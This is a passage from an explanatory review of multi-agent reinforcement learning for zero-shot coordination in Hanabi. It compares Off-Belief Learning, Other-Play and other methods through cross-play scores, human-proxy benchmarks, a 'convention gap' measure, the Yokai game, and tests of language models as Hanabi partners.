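r′ₜ + r′ₜ₊₁ + max_a Q(a | τ′ⁱₜ₊₂)

Here r′ₜ and r′ₜ₊₁ are the points from the two moves in the copy, and the last term is the estimated value of Alice's next turn there. Hu and colleagues call this a fictitious transition. The real game only supplies positions to learn from.

In the earlier example, a hint points out one green card at the start of a game. A self-play partner might give this hint only when the card is playable, so the receiver learns that playing it always works. In the copied game, the card is playable only about three times in ten, regardless of how the partner chose the hint, so the receiver learns to wait for more information.

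This procedure chooses the action with the highest Q-value instead of using the softmax rule, and both networks are approximations. The uniqueness proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to the Hanabi agents, and only cross-play can show whether separate runs agree.

### Scores with strangers and with a human clone

Hu and colleagues trained every level five times and tested each pairing on 5,000 two-player games under the strict scoring rule. The twelve SAD agents in the table come from the earlier Other-Play experiments, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

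| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.80 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 15.61 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.02 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.00 |

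Level 1 of Off-Belief Learning (OBL) scores nearly 21 points without any conventions, and almost as many when paired with independently trained agents. By level 4, OBL matches Other-Play in self-play and scores two points more in cross-play.

The three bots stand in for partners with different habits. Rank Bot signals that a card should be played by hinting its rank. For example, if the red stack has reached 2 and the partner draws the red 3, Rank Bot hints "3". Rank Bot is one of the five Other-Play agents, which explains why Other-Play scores highly with it. Color Bot was trained the same way, but with an early reward for colour hints, and it communicates mainly through them. OBL's score with Color Bot rises at every level, but its score with Rank Bot peaks at level 2. The conventions that form at higher levels seem to suit partners who hint colours.

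Clone Bot learned to imitate human moves from 208,974 games on the website Board Game Arena. When paired with this bot, OBL level 1 already has about 70 per cent of level 4's advantage over Other-Play, so most of that advantage comes from dropping private meanings. In three-player games, Clone Bot averaged 17.46 with copies of itself, 12.18 with Other-Play and 14.09 with OBL level 2, the best of the OBL levels. Clone Bot is a limited stand-in for people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) has since introduced human proxies that play considerably better with copies of themselves than pure imitators do.

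Much simpler methods have caught up with OBL. In Hu and colleagues' tests, k-level reasoning scored only 17.17 in cross-play. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) traced the weakness to training one level at a time. Level 5 averaged 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs, because it had learned its partner's accidental habits. Training all levels at once made those habits harder to exploit, because the partner kept changing. Cross-play rose to 22.14, although level 1, which responds to a random partner, still scored only about 4.

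Cui and colleagues then trained one more agent to play with all the levels. It scored 23.29 in cross-play and 16.59 with Clone Bot, close to OBL, and its training didn't need a simulator that can restart a game with a different hand. Forkel and colleagues' stronger entropy bonus later produced higher two-player cross-play scores than any version of OBL. OBL's remaining advantage is that designers can control where conventions come from.

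### Errors that build up

Even in the cat-or-dog game, OBL runs began to disagree at higher levels. A level-1 Alice almost never uses the light, so the next level has very little data on what it means. In theory, seeing the light should leave both animals equally likely. But Bob prefers guessing to bailing out once he thinks either animal is more than 52.5 per cent likely, so a small estimation error is enough to give the light a private meaning. Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation as a remedy.

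In Hanabi, the belief model is trained on one level's games but used on the next level's. The difference between the two is largest at the start, where a model trained on random play is used on games that reach 20 points. Cui, Hu and colleagues, in *Off-Team Learning* (2022), deliberately made the problem worse by allowing only two lives and removing the program's check for impossible hands. The belief model then produced a possible hand on only about 83 per cent of turns. Training it on positions from the next level's games as well, with the hidden cards resampled to fit the original policy, raised that rate above 99.5 per cent and level 1's cross-play score from 16.71 to 21.15.

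Under the normal rules, plain OBL's cross-play score peaked at 24.10 on level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. When Cui and colleagues trained both the policies and the belief models on a wider range of games, including games between neighbouring levels, the score kept improving and reached 24.30.

OBL still had difficulty with unfamiliar partners. Adding 3,200 recorded games by Clone Bot to OBL's training raised its score with that bot only from 16.19 to 16.64. When plain OBL and Clone Bot lost all their lives, Cui and colleagues attributed only 11 per cent of the losses to OBL and the rest to Clone Bot, perhaps because Clone Bot misread OBL's hints or plays poorly in positions that were rare in the human games it learned from.

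OBL also needs more computation when turns are complex. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Yokai, where a player takes several steps per turn. With two players, each fictitious transition takes eight steps in Yokai, compared with two in Hanabi. Hints in Yokai can also be false, so the belief model has less grounded information to work with. Wolski and colleagues tested only Other-Play across different implementations, and it is still unknown whether OBL would hold up as well.

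Finally, an agent trained with OBL cannot learn a partner's habits during a game. However often Rank Bot hints the rank of a playable card, the agent keeps interpreting those hints as if the policy one level below had given them. Hu and colleagues note that people adapt to each other and introduce new conventions as they play, and conclude that agents will need fundamentally new methods to do the same.

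## Do these agents play well with people, and do the findings hold outside Hanabi?

In Hu and colleagues' test with 20 board-game players, people scored more with an Other-Play bot than with a self-play bot, but the test didn't compare either bot with a hand-written program. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a hand-written program. According to Fukushima and colleagues' summary, scores were similar, but people preferred SmartBot.

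That left open whether people would prefer any learned agent to a rule-based one. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) tested this with 241 people and a wider range of agents, including some trained with Off-Belief Learning (OBL). Each person played four two-player games with each of two randomly chosen agents, without knowing what either was. OBL agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, and people preferred them to the rule-based agents. SmartBot and an Other-Play agent received comparable ratings. This is direct evidence that people like playing with OBL agents, though Siu and colleagues' result shows that people's ratings of an agent can differ from how well it scores.

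Ratings also depend on the questions asked. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, using games played by 94 people. They played two games each with another person, a hand-written agent called Piers and a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers.

How an agent chooses its hints matters a great deal to people. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 games from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues. In these games, 228 people played with three hand-written agents. Outer gives hints that convey a lot of information. Intentional picks each hint to prompt a particular next action from the person. Full does this too, and also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

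Outer's hints ruled out the most possibilities across the whole hand. But when people played a card on the turn after one of these hints, the play failed 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent after hints from the other two agents. Under the strict scoring rule, teams averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional. People probably looked for an intention behind Outer's hints and took many of them as requests to play, when Outer was only describing cards.

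### Stand-ins for human players

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so researchers often test agents with human proxies, which are programs meant to play like people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They first trained networks to imitate human moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. Networks trained only by imitation play badly in positions that rarely occur in the human games. In three-player games with copies of themselves, they scored zero about 71 per cent of the time.

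Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained the imitators further in self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play:

loss = (1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · D_KL(imitator ‖ proxy)

L_PPO is the standard loss in PPO training, which trains the agent to score higher. D_KL measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the imitator's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. After this training, the three-player proxies scored zero in only about 0.3 per cent of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 with copies of themselves, three to four points more than the imitators.

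To check that the proxies still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues had them predict moves in human games left out of training. In two-player games, the proxies' first choice matched the human move 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the imitators' did. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and knew about as much about the cards they played. The researchers based these checks on recorded human games and have not yet run games between proxies and people, which they call the ultimate validation.

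Anyone can enter an agent in the challenge, but the proxies stay on a server and each entrant gets only 1,000 games with them. Entrants may train on a small public set of human games, which includes 1,858 two-player games. The table gives two-player scores under the strict rule.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitator | Small set | 19.41 | 20 |
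| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play with PPO | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitator | Small set | 2.12 | 0 |
| Best response to an imitator, outside the contest | Full set | 22.59 | 23 |

A best response is an agent trained to play as well as possible with one fixed partner, here a model that imitates human players. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents, including earlier versions of each. One sentence in the paper ranks the best response first among the two-player entries, but the results table and the rest of the text rank OBL first.

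OBL, which used no human games, outperformed agents that had learned from 1,858 of them. Learning from the full set of more than 100,000 games added about another point and a half. Other-Play had a median score of 19 but a mean of only 13.91, so it probably played well in most games and lost all its lives in many of the others.

OBL level 4 had averaged only 16.00 with Clone Bot, the earlier imitator of human players. The new proxies are stronger players and come from a different website, so the higher score doesn't mean OBL has improved. OBL has no three-player result because Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained three-player OBL agent. They trained the self-play and fictitious co-play agents only once each, and chance has a large effect on how well such agents play with a given partner.

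The proxies represent one community, the players on hanab.live, who learn the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies that they combine in different ways. An agent that plays well with these proxies may do worse with beginners who don't know the conventions.

### Measuring what goes beyond the literal hint

A score with a proxy doesn't reveal which conventions an agent shares with people. Fukushima and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual failures, which they call the convention gap, can help with this:

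convention gap = average predicted chance of failure − actual failure rate

The prediction uses only visible cards and the literal content of hints. Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5, while the red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can also see a red 2, 3 and 4 and a blue 3 elsewhere. Eight unseen cards still fit the hints: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the blue 2 and 5, and two blue 4s. If no hint restricts the player's other cards, all eight are equally likely. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s are playable, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8. If plays like this succeed more than 3/8 of the time, the gap is positive.

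Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap averages zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. They then measured this gap for OBL agents playing with copies of themselves.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
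| OBL level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| OBL level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| OBL level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| OBL level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

OBL level 1 learns to read hints literally, and its gap is close to zero. Each higher level plays cards that look riskier if hints are read literally, but from level 2 on, only 2 to 3 per cent of plays fail. This supports Hu and colleagues' account of how OBL reintroduces conventions.

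Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, broke the gap down by situation. At level 5, about three quarters of it comes from cards played right after a colour hint pointed to them. If the hints carried only their literal meaning, 41 per cent of these plays would be expected to fail, but fewer than 1 per cent do. The agents have in effect learned that a colour hint means "play that card", which fits the rise in OBL's scores with Color Bot at higher levels. People have almost exactly the same gap in this situation.

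People and agents differ mainly in their use of hints that point to one card but lead the partner to play another. The H-Group conventions include such a move, called a finesse, in which the partner understands the hint as a request to play a different card from an agreed position in the hand. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about another card, the predicted failure rate was about 70 per cent, but the actual rate was under 6 per cent. Level 5 rarely makes such plays and gains little from the hint when it does.

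Training more levels might not help, because an OBL agent can infer something about one card from a hint about another only if the level below already used hints that way. Fukushima and Puphal suggest this as a possible explanation, and found that depth of reasoning alone doesn't account for the difference.

A larger gap does not mean better play. Level 5 averaged 24.16 points, while the human games, which had a larger gap, averaged about 18.5. A player who waits until every card is certain has a gap of zero and never makes a mistake, but may use up too many hints. Among Eger and colleagues' agents, Full had a gap of 17 percentage points on its own plays and failed about 15 per cent of the time, while Outer and Intentional had gaps near zero and almost never failed.

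The size of a gap is also a poor measure of how much the team depends on a particular convention. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the average score fell by only 2 points, because the agents often played the card a turn later instead. Forbidding the agents to play such cards while only their colour was known lowered the average by 5.8 points.

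### A harder game

Cross-play between separately trained agents is no longer very difficult in Hanabi. The strong entropy bonus that Forkel and colleagues used with two and three players also works in larger teams. With a weak bonus, their four-player agents averaged 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play. With a stronger bonus and a network that processes public and private information separately, four-player agents averaged 24.30 in cross-play and five-player agents averaged 23.59. Their version of OBL reached 24.30 with two players and 24.47 with three. In all these tests, agents played with others trained by the same method, so the scores don't measure how well they would play with people.

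Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested whether the same methods work in Yokai. In the version they used most, players must group nine face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and then either reveals a hint card or places one already revealed. A hint card can show several colours, and players may place it on a card of a different colour. Players can also end the game early, which earns many more points if the cards are correctly grouped but loses the game if they aren't. A team that groups the cards correctly but never ends early can score at most 4.

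The table shows two-player results. To separate coordination from memory, the program kept showing agents the colours of cards they had already looked at.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| PPO with a strong entropy bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| OBL level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Every method scores lower with unfamiliar partners, and the methods rank differently than in Hanabi, where the entropy bonus comes first and Other-Play last. Even OBL's level 4, the best of its five levels, scores lower in cross-play than a cautious team could without ever ending the game early. Higher levels of OBL improved self-play but didn't consistently improve cross-play, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues have no explanation for this. Five people averaged 5.7 over 25 games without the memory aid, but this is only a rough guide because the sample is so small.

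Other-Play's result depended on which symmetries the researchers supplied. Agents trained with only the colours relabelled scored 7.6 in self-play and 2.1 in cross-play. Rotating the board as well raised the cross-play score to 4.8, presumably because agents could no longer rely on private conventions about where to gather cards.

The entropy bonus has a different weakness. In three-player Yokai, the agents that Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained with a strong bonus learned to end the game on the first move. Benintendi and colleagues also found that in the Card Alignment Game, the gap between self-play and cross-play remained at every bonus strength they tried. In the cooking game OvercookedV2, the gap closed only after self-play had become much worse.

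Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that Yokai is harder specifically as a coordination problem, since agents do well there with copies of themselves. This holds for the small version with the memory aid, but in the full 16-card game, ordinary PPO scored zero even in self-play.

### Language models as partners

Language models can play Hanabi from a written description of the game. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 of them, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five. The best models scored 15 to 18 points under the lenient scoring rule. When the models had to keep track of past hints themselves, scores fell by about 1.2 points for o3 and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

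Ramesh and colleagues also mixed two models. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, so mixing the models didn't cause the kind of collapse seen when separately trained self-play agents play together. This is encouraging, but it is only one pair of models, and neither plays well enough to rely on very elaborate signals.

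DeepSeek-R1 had done much worse in Dizdarević and colleagues' 2025 tests with the two-player proxies. It averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when the prompt described the H-Group conventions, and at least half its games scored zero with either prompt. Those tests used the strict rule and only 100 games, and the best models are now well ahead of DeepSeek-R1. The improvement from describing the conventions is still interesting because a language model can learn a community's rules from text, without the new training an OBL agent would need.

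Different assumptions about conventions still caused most failures when Hayler and colleagues had models play a reduced version of Hanabi. In a typical failure, the player receiving a hint wrongly assumed that its partner was following the Good Touch Principle, a human convention that players hint only at cards the team will eventually play.

Telling a model that its partner is identical can make coordination worse. In the cat-or-dog game, GPT-5.2 had paid to show its partner the animal about 75 per cent of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was another instance of the same model, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on whether it saw a cat or a dog, so the light carried no information.

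Hayler and colleagues gave language models written principles of coordination that warn against arbitrary conventions. With these principles, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of nine small games, and GPT-5.2 did so in five. But in games where partners had time to establish a convention, the principles made the models keep choosing the safe option. Hayler and colleagues expect OBL to have the same problem.

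### One shared score

Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative AI*, argued that machines must learn to find common ground with people and each other. Ruhdorfer and colleagues describe common ground as the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let partners interpret each other's actions. Hanabi is a good test of this because players can together see most of the cards and still fail if they misunderstand a hint.

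But all players receive the same score in Hanabi, Yokai and the language-model games, so no player can gain by deceiving a partner, and nobody has to bargain over who benefits. When two self-driving cars from different companies meet at a narrow tunnel, they have to agree on which goes first, and each may prefer to go first itself. Methods for zero-shot coordination address the need to agree, but not this possible conflict of interest.
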